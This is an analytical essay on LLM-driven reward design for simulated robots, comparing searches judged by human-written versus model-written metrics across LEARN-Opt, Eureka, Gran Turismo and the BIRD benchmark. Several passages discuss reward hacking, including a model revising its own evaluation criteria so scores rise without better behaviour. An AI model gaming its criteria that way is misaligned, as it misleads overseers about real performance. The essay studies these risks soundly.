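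The average gives every subtask the same weight. In one published example, a robot had to plug a charger into a socket. It got full marks for reaching, grasping and lifting the charger, 0.5 for lining up the plug and 0 for inserting it, so it averaged 0.70 without completing the task. A robot that handled the first four subtasks clumsily, for 0.5 each, but inserted the plug would average 0.60 and rank lower. Partial credit is helpful early in a search, when no policy completes the task, but the final result should probably count for more later.

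Along with the images, the judge's prompt contains the candidate's reward code, the value of each reward component over time, and an instruction to use those values as evidence. In a task where a humanoid pushes a package, the judge supported its score for hand contact by citing the contact reward. Each candidate defines that reward in its own way, so a lenient definition could make the same behaviour look better.

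People's definition of success is also used in the search, because the models that write the subtasks and rewards see the environment's code, including the benchmark's success condition. The criteria therefore don't come from the instruction alone, although the judge produces the ranking.

### Fixing the criteria or revising them

LEARN-Opt writes its metrics in the first round and keeps them in later rounds. After each round, the Reward Design Agent may reword one subtask based on the judge's account of what the winner did wrong.

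In the charger example, the robot hovered in front of the socket. The fourth subtask was to move there and align the plug, and hovering largely satisfied it. The revised subtask also required the tip of the plug to touch the opening gently. In the package example, the robot pushed with its torso and forearms, although the third subtask called for both hands on the box. The model reworded this subtask to require flat palms and continuous contact with both hands. It also changed the reward, multiplying the term for moving the box by the contact value of the hand with weaker contact. A fixed metric based on the distance between package and target would have kept rewarding pushing with the torso.

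Both revisions brought the criteria closer to the instruction, but the same procedure could move them away from it. The model has just been shown what the policy does, and it can remove a mismatch by changing the criterion instead of the behaviour. If the subtask became "push the box with the upper body", the score would rise even though the robot behaved the same way. The Reward Design Agent limits this risk somewhat by keeping the original instruction in the prompt and letting the model revise only one subtask at a time, but no person checks the new wording.

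Revising the criteria also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Suppose a policy scores 0.80 under a loose set of subtasks, and a better policy later scores 0.75 under a stricter set. A search that returns the highest-scoring policy across all rounds would return the worse one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the criteria used to grade language models, warns that apparent progress may come from a change in the standard. It suggests keeping broad criteria fixed and adjusting only the details.

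Evidence from language models suggests that revising criteria can be worthwhile. In *RARE* (2026), criteria stopped being informative during training once all eight sampled responses received full marks. Two training runs then continued from the same checkpoint, one with the original criteria and one with revised criteria. The run with revised criteria led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. *SkillCoach* (2026) compares revised criteria with a human-written reference, and their coverage of its key points rose from 71.56 to 83.70. The human reference was needed to establish that these criteria had improved rather than drifted.

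LEARN-Opt has less need to revise its metrics for the first of these reasons, because average speed can always separate a faster ant from a slower one, whereas a subtask score can't rise above 1. Its metrics can still be wrong, but because they are code, a corrected version can run on every stored rollout in moments. A search could then re-rank all its earlier policies by the same standard without retraining any of them.

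## What is lost when the human metric is removed

A supervised search uses the human metric both to pick the winner of each round and to give the generator feedback on how well that winner did. Three experiments remove human judgement from one or both of these steps. Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with a version that uses human metrics for both. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues removed a person's written feedback from their Gran Turismo search, where a model judge picked the winners with and without that feedback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares two searches that get the same kind of written feedback but pick their winners differently.

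### LEARN-Opt against itself

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of their five tasks. They then repeated the experiment with their own human metrics in place of the council, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They also ran Nvidia's version of Eureka, which used the same human metrics.

Each run ends with one reward function. To grade it, the researchers trained five policies, one with the random seed that the search had used and four with new seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training. They then applied the human metric to each policy in 128 simulations with different starting states. The score on the search's seed matters to someone who only wants a good policy and can keep the one the search found, while the scores on new seeds matter to someone who wants to reuse the reward function.

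The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten runs on the seed used in the search. The default reward is the hand-written one that comes with the simulator, and its scores come from the new seeds.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.28 ± 2.23 | 6.27 ± 2.40 | 8.12 ± 0.42 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
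| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.14 ± 1.26 | 4.93 ± 0.67 | 5.33 ± 0.32 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.38 ± 0.37 |

Human metrics raised the ant's average speed from 6.27 to 8.12 and cut the quadcopter's average distance from its target from 0.64 to 0.35. The humanoid improved a little, and the cabinet hardly improved at all. Cartpole is too easy to show much. On new seeds, the pole typically strayed between four and five degrees from upright with or without the human metric. Chance could explain some of these differences, since each version had only ten runs. The ant's gain is about 2.4 times its standard error, and the quadcopter's and humanoid's gains are each about 1.7 times theirs.

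The human metrics also made the results on the ant and the quadcopter much more consistent. Among ten numbers, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so even the slowest ant with human metrics must have reached a speed of about 6.8. Without them, the average was 6.27 and the best run reached 8.33, with a spread so wide that at least one run must have ended below 4. By the same reasoning, at least one quadcopter without human metrics stayed more than 1.1 from its target on average, over twice the distance under the default reward.

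On these two tasks, removing the human metric therefore mainly removes protection against bad runs. This is consistent with a search that starts each round from a single winner.

All of LEARN-Opt's averages in the table get worse on new seeds, with or without human metrics. The search keeps whatever did best on one seed, which is partly luck. Human metrics still help on the same two tasks, raising the ant's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cutting the quadcopter's distance from 0.75 to 0.46, but this only brings the average reward function back to about the default's level.

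Without human metrics, LEARN-Opt and Eureka both averaged worse on new seeds than the default reward function on all five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls also tried LEARN-Opt with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder, and almost all of them averaged below the default too. A single run of one of these searches is therefore likely to produce a reward function somewhat worse than the one a simulator's developers would write by hand.

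### Choosing the best of ten runs

The case for LEARN-Opt depends on the best of its ten runs, where removing the human metric lowers performance very little. On the search's own seed, its best ant reached 8.33, compared with 8.77 with human metrics. The best quadcopter hovered 0.29 from its target, compared with 0.26 with human metrics, and the best results for the humanoid and the cabinet were almost identical in the two versions.

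Cardenoso and Caarls used the human metrics to find the best run. Someone without a human metric would have ten reward functions and no established way to tell which to keep. Choosing at random would give the average result.

The reported figures allow a comparison between using a human metric in every round of one search and using it only once, to choose among ten finished searches.

| Task | No human metric, average run | Human metric during the search, average run | Human metric only to pick the best of ten |
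|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.27 | 8.12 | 8.33 |
| Quadcopter (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid | 4.93 | 5.33 | 5.71 |
| Cabinet | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

On all four tasks, the final choice improved results more than supervision during the search did. On the cabinet task, it more than doubled the share of time the drawer was open, while supervision during the search made almost no difference. The last column takes ten times as much training, but the final choice takes only ten gradings, while supervising a single search takes at least forty. Someone who can't write a metric may still be able to watch ten videos and pick the best. If computing time is cheaper than people's time, it looks sensible to run several unsupervised searches and have a person choose at the end.

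Nobody has tested whether LEARN-Opt could make this final choice itself. Each run generates its own council, so scores from different runs aren't directly comparable. But because the metrics are code, one council could grade all ten final policies, or the thirty analyzers from ten runs could vote. This might expose a run whose council used an odd metric, but it wouldn't help with a mistake that most of the councils share.

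Better self-written metrics might help. LEARN-Opt found a humanoid reward that beat the default only when gpt-4.1-nano wrote the rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini wrote the metrics. But this result is only the best of several runs on one task.

### Why beating Eureka proves little about metrics

LEARN-Opt's average run beat Eureka's on the ant, humanoid and cabinet tasks, although only Eureka had human metrics. This doesn't necessarily mean that a self-written metric is at least as good as a human one.

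Comparing Eureka directly with LEARN-Opt doesn't isolate the effect of removing human metrics, because the two systems differ in too many other ways. Eureka reads the environment's source code, whereas LEARN-Opt reads a prepared description and keeps its whole search in one conversation. The version of LEARN-Opt with human metrics helps separate these effects because it uses the same metrics as Eureka. On the ant task, it averaged 8.12 to Eureka's 5.28. The rest of LEARN-Opt's design therefore added 2.84 on this task, more than the 1.85 it lost by giving up human metrics, so LEARN-Opt still outscored Eureka without them.

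The gap between LEARN-Opt and Eureka is largest on the cabinet task, where the drawer was open 36% of the time in LEARN-Opt's average run and 1% in Eureka's. Cardenoso and Caarls traced Eureka's failure to the source code it received as input, which did not match the task objective well. LEARN-Opt's description states what counts as an open drawer. When they gave LEARN-Opt human metrics on this task, its average rose only from 36% to 38%. The result is good evidence for writing clear descriptions, but it has almost no bearing on who should write the metric.

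### A person's comments in Gran Turismo

Reinforcement learning experts and game designers spent a long time refining the reward function for GT Sophy, Sony AI's champion-level driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In 2025, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a language model could write a reward function that did as well, starting from one sentence about winning races with good sportsmanship.

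The experiment compared three versions of the search, each run ten times with four rounds per run. In the full version, a person (one of the paper's authors) comments on the winner that the model judge picks. In the closed-loop version, a model also writes the comments. The third version generates a single reward per round, so there is no winner to pick, but a person still comments on the result.

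After the search, the researchers used the final reward to train drivers in full-length training runs. Each driver started last in four-lap races against 19 opponents controlled by the game. Sportsmanship is hard to score, so the researchers measured how long a driver spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They trained five copies of GT Sophy and used the highest value of each measure among the five as the limit. A driver that exceeded the limits counted as finishing last.

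| Version | Who picks the winner | Who writes the comments | Runs within the limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy | Best driver's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Model | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| Closed loop | Model | Model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| One reward per round | No choice to make | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |

For comparison, GT Sophy's best result was 318 metres, and a human expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players averaged 549.

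The full and closed-loop versions differ only in who writes the comments, so the drop from ten valid runs to three measures the effect of that change, not the effect of letting a model pick the winners. If the source of the comments made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about 0.3% of such experiments, but the gap between ten and eight could easily be chance. The person's comments therefore seem to have done more than the choice among five candidates to keep drivers within the limits.

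A likely reason is that the judge can only choose among the candidates it is given. If all five drivers in a round cut corners, it has to pick one that cuts corners. But a comment such as "the car leaves the track to overtake" can change what the generator writes next. The judge itself was fairly good. It agreed with experienced players on 74% of comparisons, while the players agreed with each other on 79%.

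In the closed-loop version, the model was prompted to summarise the driving objectively, without saying whether any behaviour was good or bad. A person could write that the driver was too aggressive and that this mattered more than its speed. Removing the human therefore also removed evaluation from the comments. A model asked to criticise the driving against the stated goal might have recovered some of the difference, especially if it were newer than GPT-4.1, which served as judge.

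As with LEARN-Opt, the best run performed much better than the typical one. The best closed-loop driver finished about as far behind the leader as GT Sophy did, but seven of the ten runs broke the limits. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that their system still needs human involvement to produce consistent results.

### One changed setting in BIRD

The best-controlled comparison of ways to pick the winning reward function comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* and its benchmark, BIRD. BIRD describes 14 published methods as lists of settings for one shared program. Methods that share a step run the same code for it, so differences in their results can't come from how each team programmed that step.

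The paper compares six of these methods and two new ones on 21 simulated tasks. Ten come from Meta-World, where a robot arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer. Five involve simple bodies in the MuJoCo simulator, such as a one-legged hopper. Four come from Assistax, where a robot helps a patient with feeding or scratching an itch. The last two come from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls.

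Equal budgets matter here because the published versions of these methods use three to eleven rounds and one to sixteen candidates per round. In BIRD, every search trains 40 policies in five rounds, except with the method CARD, which trains four. All methods use the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark, and the language model Claude Opus 5 writes all the rewards. Each method runs ten searches per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five per task on the other two benchmarks.

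The two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, differ in a single setting. ERA-U, the unsupervised one, extends the Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues and picks the winner by Opus 5's ratings of the policies. ERA-S picks the winner with a human-written measure and keeps the rest of the method, including the model's feedback on each subtask. This change may affect more than selection, however, because supervised searches in BIRD also report this measure's value to the generator.

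The human-written measure depends on the benchmark. On Meta-World, it is the same success rate used to grade the final policies, which gives ERA-S a direct advantage. On the other eleven tasks, it is the environment's built-in reward function, and the final policies are graded on a separate score, such as distance travelled. ERA-S therefore has human guidance on these tasks but can't select directly for the final grade.

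The paper ranks the methods by comparing each pair of searches by different methods on the same task. The higher score wins, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. ERA-S came first, clearly ahead of REvolve, the strongest published method. BIRD's version of REvolve uses human-written measures instead of human evaluators. ERA-U came second and clearly beat the Reward Design Agent. However, the paper also says that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method "except REvolve", which is inconsistent with second place, so it is unclear which of those two ranks higher.

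Removing human-written measures hurt performance, but the choice of method mattered more. Without these measures, ERA-U still outranked Eureka and most of the other methods that had access to them. With LEARN-Opt, a better search also made up for the lack of a human metric.

The loss is clearer in the results for individual tasks. Every method got full marks on one task. Of the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, the two tied for highest on one, and older methods led on seven.

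A separate experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. It switched 30 design choices on and off in three existing methods, over nine tasks. Only four choices clearly helped, one of which was using task success as the fitness function. The benchmark's design partly explains this result, since a search that selects for task success should do well on a benchmark that largely measures it. Still, many of the more elaborate choices made no clear difference.

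The loss probably depends on how much information the judge receives. The Reward Design Agent, the only unsupervised method among the six published ones, had less consistent results on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The paper suggests that images are enough to tell whether a robot has pressed a button but often not whether it has washed a patient properly. ERA-U's judge receives the simulator's numerical data as well as images, which should help with quantities such as speed and contact force. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Reward Design Agent did better than REvolve on HumanoidBench.

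ERA-U's success doesn't carry over directly to self-written metrics. Its judge is a strong model that looks at every new policy and can react to behaviour nobody predicted, whereas LEARN-Opt's metrics come from a small model that must decide what to measure before seeing any policy. BIRD includes no method that writes its own metrics as code, so the evidence on such metrics still comes mainly from LEARN-Opt's five tasks. Opus 5's training data may also have included these public benchmarks, in which case ERA-U would do less well on a new task.

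All these rankings refer to benchmark scores, and some of the policies that scored well behaved in ways nobody would want.

### Where human measures come back in

None of the unsupervised searches uses a human metric to pick its winners, but all three research teams used human measures to set up the system or to choose among its results.

For LEARN-Opt, human metrics were used to choose the number of analyzers and the best of ten runs. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used limits taken from GT Sophy to identify the three valid closed-loop runs in Gran Turismo. They also had their system train drivers to race in reverse and to drift, goals for which they had no reference driver, and judged those results by watching them.

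ERA-U came from a series of 24 designs. No search in the series had access to the benchmark score while it ran, but the researchers compared the designs by their success on four Meta-World tasks. They started from the Reward Design Agent and changed one choice, or a linked group of choices, at a time. The final design's success rate was 0.21 higher than the Reward Design Agent's, with the same budget of 40 policies per search. Most of the designs in between trained fewer policies, which may have lowered their scores.

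Eight of the 24 designs did worse than the method they were meant to improve. One design, which had the model write rewards from the viewpoint of different personas, scored 0.17 lower. Without the benchmark scores, the researchers would have had no reliable way to tell which changes were harmful. They also chose these settings for a search with a model judge, and ERA-S used them unchanged, so it might have beaten ERA-U by more with settings tuned for human-written measures.

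Tuning a method with human metrics is a smaller problem than choosing runs with them, because a team can tune on tasks that already have metrics and then use the method on a task that has none, provided the settings transfer. BIRD offers some evidence that they do. ERA-S and ERA-U still rank first and second when the ranking excludes the four tuning tasks, or all seven tasks used in development. Cardenoso and Caarls did not run a comparable check on LEARN-Opt's settings.

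Choosing among runs requires a new judgement for every new task, and there is no human metric to base it on. Results from the best of ten runs therefore don't apply to someone who runs a search once and uses whatever it produces. In the closed-loop version of the Gran Turismo search, that person would have had a 70% chance of getting a driver that broke the limits.

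## Why the evaluation is circular and what selection does with its errors

In Cardenoso and Caarls's main experiments with LEARN-Opt, the same small model wrote both the rewards and the metrics that ranked them, from the same system description and task objective. If the model misreads the description, the same mistake can end up in both the reward and the metric. The policy then learns the wrong behaviour, the metric gives it a high score, and the search keeps the reward.

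The evaluation is still circular when a model judge replaces the metric. In the unsupervised searches that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, the model that writes the rewards also judges the policies, using its own interpretation of the task to decide whether the behaviour it sees is good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in language models trained on feedback from other models, where the reward signal inherits the judge's blind spots.

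### What agreement between reward and metric is worth

When a policy trained on a reward scores well on the metric, the reward and the metric represent the task similarly. How strongly this suggests that they represent it correctly depends on how independently the language model produced them.

Suppose a description has two possible readings and the model picks the wrong one 20% of the time. If it reads the text independently for the reward and for the metric, both readings are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When the two agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If the model always uses the same reading for both, they always agree, and the chance that they are right stays at 80%. If it reuses one reading in half the cases and reads independently in the rest, the chance that they are right when they agree is 86%.

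The reward and the metric are both based on the person's description of the goal. The model adds general knowledge, for example that people usually want a running robot to stay on its feet. This is useful, but the reward and the metric draw on the same knowledge, so comparing them can't recover something the person meant but didn't write down.

The search does get outside information from the simulator. A language model may predict that a reward will produce fast running, but if the ant ends up on its back, the recorded speed will show that the prediction was wrong. The search can test whether a policy achieves X by training it in simulation and measuring the result.

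Nothing in the loop tests whether X is the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the distinction between the goal and what the agent optimises by treating the true reward as a random variable unknown to the agent, which optimises an approximation. More rollouts give the agent more information about what optimising the approximation leads to, but they aren't labelled with the true reward.

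Even checking whether a policy achieves X requires a measurement that works. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, during the construction of its benchmark, the judge scored video clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome. People discovered this by looking at the clips, which were then rendered again. The paper also reports finding inaccurate task descriptions.

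### Mistaken metrics, incomplete metrics and ambiguous descriptions

A metric is mistaken if it doesn't measure what the description asks for, like the generated check that measured the robot's distance from the target zone instead of the cube's. Anyone can find such errors by comparing the code with the description, without knowing anything else about what the person wants, and a more capable model should make fewer of them.

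An incomplete metric measures only part of what the person wants. The ant's average speed is a correct measure of how fast it runs, but it doesn't measure whether the gait would damage a real robot's joints. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse what happens to the parts that an evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure.

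In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality. Its behaviour depends on an effective weight for each dimension:

- for a measured dimension, λr + (1 − λ)w;
- for an unmeasured dimension, (1 − λ)w.

Here w is how much the dimension matters to the person, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the person's actual priorities, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unmeasured dimension, and usually puts in less.

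For example, suppose speed and gentle movement matter equally, the evaluation covers only speed, w and r are both 1, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort. Splitting the effort evenly is ideal and gives a total quality of 1.41. With λ at 0.5, 80% of the effort goes into speed and the total is 1.34. With λ at 0.9, 99% goes into speed and the total is 1.09.

In a reward search, the generator may add a penalty for rough movement without being asked. This penalty is like the part of the weight that still follows the person's priorities. But if gentle movement is slower and the metric only measures speed, the search will tend to discard candidates with the penalty. The model assumes that the dimensions compete for effort. If a steadier gait is also faster, selecting for speed improves both.

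It is hard to tell in advance which omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues found that simplifications of the true reward that seem natural often leave reward hacking possible.

When a task description is ambiguous, a metric can match the text and still miss the goal. "Open the cabinet door" could be measured by how far the door opened at its widest, how far open it was at the end, or the share of time it was open, and which of two policies scored better depended on the metric. Checking the code more carefully doesn't help, because all three metrics are consistent with the text. A better model may guess more accurately what most people would mean, but only the person who wrote the description can say what they meant.

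### How much of the apparent gain is real

All these faults weaken the connection between the metric and what the person wants. A simple statistical model shows how much a search still gains when that connection is weak.

Let M be a candidate's value on the metric and Q its true quality, meaning how good the person would find the policy if they knew everything about it. Both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

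Q = rM + √(1 − r²) · e

where e is the part of the quality that the metric doesn't capture. It has an average of 0 and is independent of M. The search picks the candidate with the highest M, and since this choice is unrelated to e, the winner's e is still 0 on average. The winner's expected true quality is therefore

E[Q] = r · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal numbers. It is 1.42 for the eight candidates in one of LEARN-Opt's rounds and 2.16 for the 40 in a whole search. The table shows what this means for a metric that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and 0.4 with an unwanted side effect, such as the force on the robot's joints.

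| Quantity, in standard deviations above average | Correlation with the metric | Best of 8 | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 1 | 1.42 | 2.16 |
| True quality | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Side effect | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

On average, the search finds better policies, but only half of the improvement on the metric is an improvement in quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner is still worse than an average candidate in about 22% of searches with eight candidates and 11% of those with 40.

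*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a rough idea of realistic correlations. Two of its researchers watched policies and rated how fully each completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World, 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. For these correlations, the formula gives the best of 40 candidates an expected quality of 1.69, 0.78 and 0.56. The two lower correlations may be partly due to raters having trouble judging force or speed from video. All three are for metrics written by people, so they only suggest a plausible range for metrics that models write themselves.

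Selecting from 40 candidates with a metric whose correlation is 0.26 gains less than selecting from eight with a metric whose correlation is 0.5. Improving the metric can therefore help more than training five times as many policies.

The side effect grows even though nobody selects for it. If the person considers one standard deviation of extra joint force as bad as c standard deviations of lost quality, the net gain is (0.5 − 0.4c) · m(n), which is negative when c is more than 1.25. At c = 1.5, the best of eight is 0.14 worse than an average candidate, and the best of 40 is 0.22 worse. In that case, a larger search makes the result worse on average while the metric keeps improving.

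Circularity can lower r. Suppose the task is to push a cube into a zone, but the metric mistakenly measures the robot's position instead of the cube's. If the rewards measure the cube correctly, the better policies bring the robot into the zone along with the cube, so the faulty metric still correlates somewhat with success. If the rewards contain the same mistake, the policies differ mainly in how well the robot reaches the zone, and the cube's position is largely accidental, so the metric is almost useless for choosing among them.

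### When a larger search backfires

The formula treats the candidates as independent draws, but each round revises the last winner, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients of existing reward terms. Forty such candidates vary less than 40 independent ones, so 2.16 is probably too high. But a flaw that helped one reward win carries over to the next batch, and the formula doesn't account for that either.

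A more serious problem is that a metric's errors may be heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. In a simulator, for example, a policy might exploit a bug in the physics that throws the agent forward at an impossible speed.

Suppose each candidate has a 1-in-40 chance of exploiting a flaw like this. An exploit beats every normal candidate on the metric, but its true quality is one standard deviation below average. The other candidates follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.5. With eight candidates, the search has an 18% chance of including at least one exploit, and the winner's expected quality is 0.40. With 40 candidates, the chance rises to 64% and the expected quality falls to −0.24, which is worse than picking a candidate at random.

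The correlation may also be weaker among the top candidates by the metric than among all candidates. The formula already allows for the weakening that occurs because top candidates differ less from each other, which reduces an overall correlation of 0.5 to 0.23 among the top tenth. But it fails if the relationship itself changes, for example if running faster is better up to a point, beyond which faster policies are flailing. A model judge may also distinguish less accurately among good policies than among bad ones.

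Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) show in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward function learned from data can have a small average error on that data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one available, because training leads the policy into situations that were rare in the data. The same could happen with a self-written metric checked only on ordinary rollouts. A high correlation over a random sample of policies is therefore weaker evidence about the winning policy than it seems.

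### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts know the gap between a winner's estimated and actual value as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if no estimate is biased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

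This example corresponds to a correlation of 0, since the options all have the same true value and the estimates can only rank them by error. The curse is milder when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the numbers in their paper, but this pattern remained.

Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected before measuring. In the normal model, this means multiplying a candidate's lead on the metric by the correlation r, so a lead of 2.16 becomes 1.08 when r is 0.5. If the metric is equally reliable for every candidate, the adjustment makes the forecast of the winner's quality more accurate but doesn't change which candidate wins.

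The adjustment also requires an estimate of r, which takes an independent measure of true quality for at least a sample of policies. An unsupervised search doesn't have that measure, and agreement among the analyzers in LEARN-Opt's council can't replace it because the analyzers can share mistakes.

Luck explains part of why LEARN-Opt's winning rewards did worse on new random seeds. Training each candidate on several seeds would reduce this error, but it would not correct a metric that measures the wrong quantity.

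Goodhart's law is the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the measure contains error, so selecting for high values also selects for error. The normal model describes this case.
- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not at extreme values, as with running that turns into flailing.
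- Causal: the measure and the goal usually occur together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. A robot that pushes a cube into a zone ends up in the zone, but driving there alone doesn't move the cube.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the measure for purposes of its own. This applies less clearly to a simulated ant, which has no purpose beyond its reward.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism. Any of the first three mechanisms could make the winner of a search perform worse than expected, and each calls for a different response. More rollouts reduce random error, a smaller search may avoid the extremes, and a metric that measures the wrong object needs to be rewritten.

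Goodhart's law, as usually worded, is too strong for the regressional case. If the metric has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and the errors are normal, it remains useful however large the search is. A larger search only makes the metric overestimate the winner by more.

### Human metrics are proxies too

A defender of self-written metrics can object that these problems are not specific to language models. People also write metrics that leave things out, measure the wrong quantity or follow an ambiguous instruction, and a search exploits those errors in the same way. The formula includes r and n but no term for who wrote the metric. If a careless human metric has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and a self-written one has 0.6, the self-written one is twice as good for selection.

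Evidence from human designers supports the objection. Booth and colleagues found that most experts' rewards failed to encode the hunger-and-thirst task. They also looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that one they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

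The 68% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Participants chose their own algorithm and settings, but Booth and colleagues used standard ones for this test, so a reward could count as overfitted even if it suited the participant's setup. Each session also lasted only an hour, and most participants were students. Still, trained people often failed to recognise the better of two rewards, even in a very small world.

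But these were failures of reward functions, and Booth and colleagues could detect them because they had a separate metric. If they had graded each agent by its own designer's reward, the agent whose reward made it optimal to drink forever would have done very well. Their study is therefore evidence that designers need an independent check, and the self-written metric in LEARN-Opt is less independent.

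A human metric can be independent because its author knows more about the goal than the description contains. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, even if the reward they write down is wrong. For example, someone who wants a cabinet opened knows whether it should stay open, even if they didn't write that down. Their metric may contain errors, but it is less likely to repeat the errors a language model makes when reading the description.

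People are also accountable for their metrics in a way that a model in the loop is not. When a policy looks wrong, the designer can watch the rollout, say what the metric was supposed to capture and correct it, and may have to answer for the result. A model can also explain its metric, but it relies on the same description and probably the same misreading.

Human authorship doesn't guarantee either advantage. For example, the human metric for the cabinet uses the same threshold as the description LEARN-Opt received. Someone who approves a model's draft without checking it adds little. But a search could gain some independence if a second person described the task separately and a different model received that description, though different models often make the same mistakes.

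### Treating the stated objective as evidence

If every written objective is likely to be flawed, an agent could treat the one it is given as a clue to the goal instead of as the goal itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) develops this idea for reward functions. It assumes that a designer picks a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind. The method then uses the written reward and those environments to infer which goals the designer might have had.

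In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The designer tests the reward on maps with dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. When the robot later encounters lava, a literal reading of the reward gives no reason to avoid it. But a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original maps, so the designer's choice is no evidence that lava is safe.

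The mathematics starts from the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original environment. Let φ be a list of the average features of that behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass, dirt and lava. If the true reward gives these features the weights w, the behaviour is worth w · φ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the written reward is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

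P(w) is how plausible the weights were beforehand, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that a w doesn't seem likelier just because it gives every behaviour a high reward. On maps without lava, the lava entry in φ is always 0, so the weight on lava has no effect on the result and the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

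Planning with the average of all the likely rewards would turn this uncertainty back into a single number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of likely rewards and have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of them. On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no lava detector. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could easily mistake lava for the target.

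Booth and colleagues' results fit the assumption behind the method. In their study, 83% of participants submitted a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. Many rewards were therefore reasonable evidence of what the designer wanted in the easy layouts, even though they worked poorly as instructions in the hard ones.

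To apply this to a self-written metric, one has to treat the person's description as the evidence, because the person knew the goal when writing it. The metric is the model's interpretation of that evidence, and counting it as a second observation would make the evaluation circular again. A search could instead draft several metrics as possible interpretations of the description and keep all of them under consideration.

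In the cabinet example, this can change which policy is chosen. Policy A won the vote because two of the three metrics favoured it. Dividing each policy's value on each metric by the higher of the two values gives policy A scores of 1.00 for the furthest opening, 0.28 for the final opening and 1.00 for the share of time open. Policy B scores 0.95, 1.00 and 0.40. The worst score is 0.28 for A and 0.40 for B, so a search that guards against the worst reading would choose B. This result depends on how the metrics are scaled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that their robot's choices depended on the reference point from which they measured reward.

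The method has other limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. The true goal, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities considered, so drafting ten metrics doesn't help if none of them measures the ant's heading. The original model also assumes that the designer's errors are fairly simple and unsystematic, but a misread description causes the same error repeatedly.

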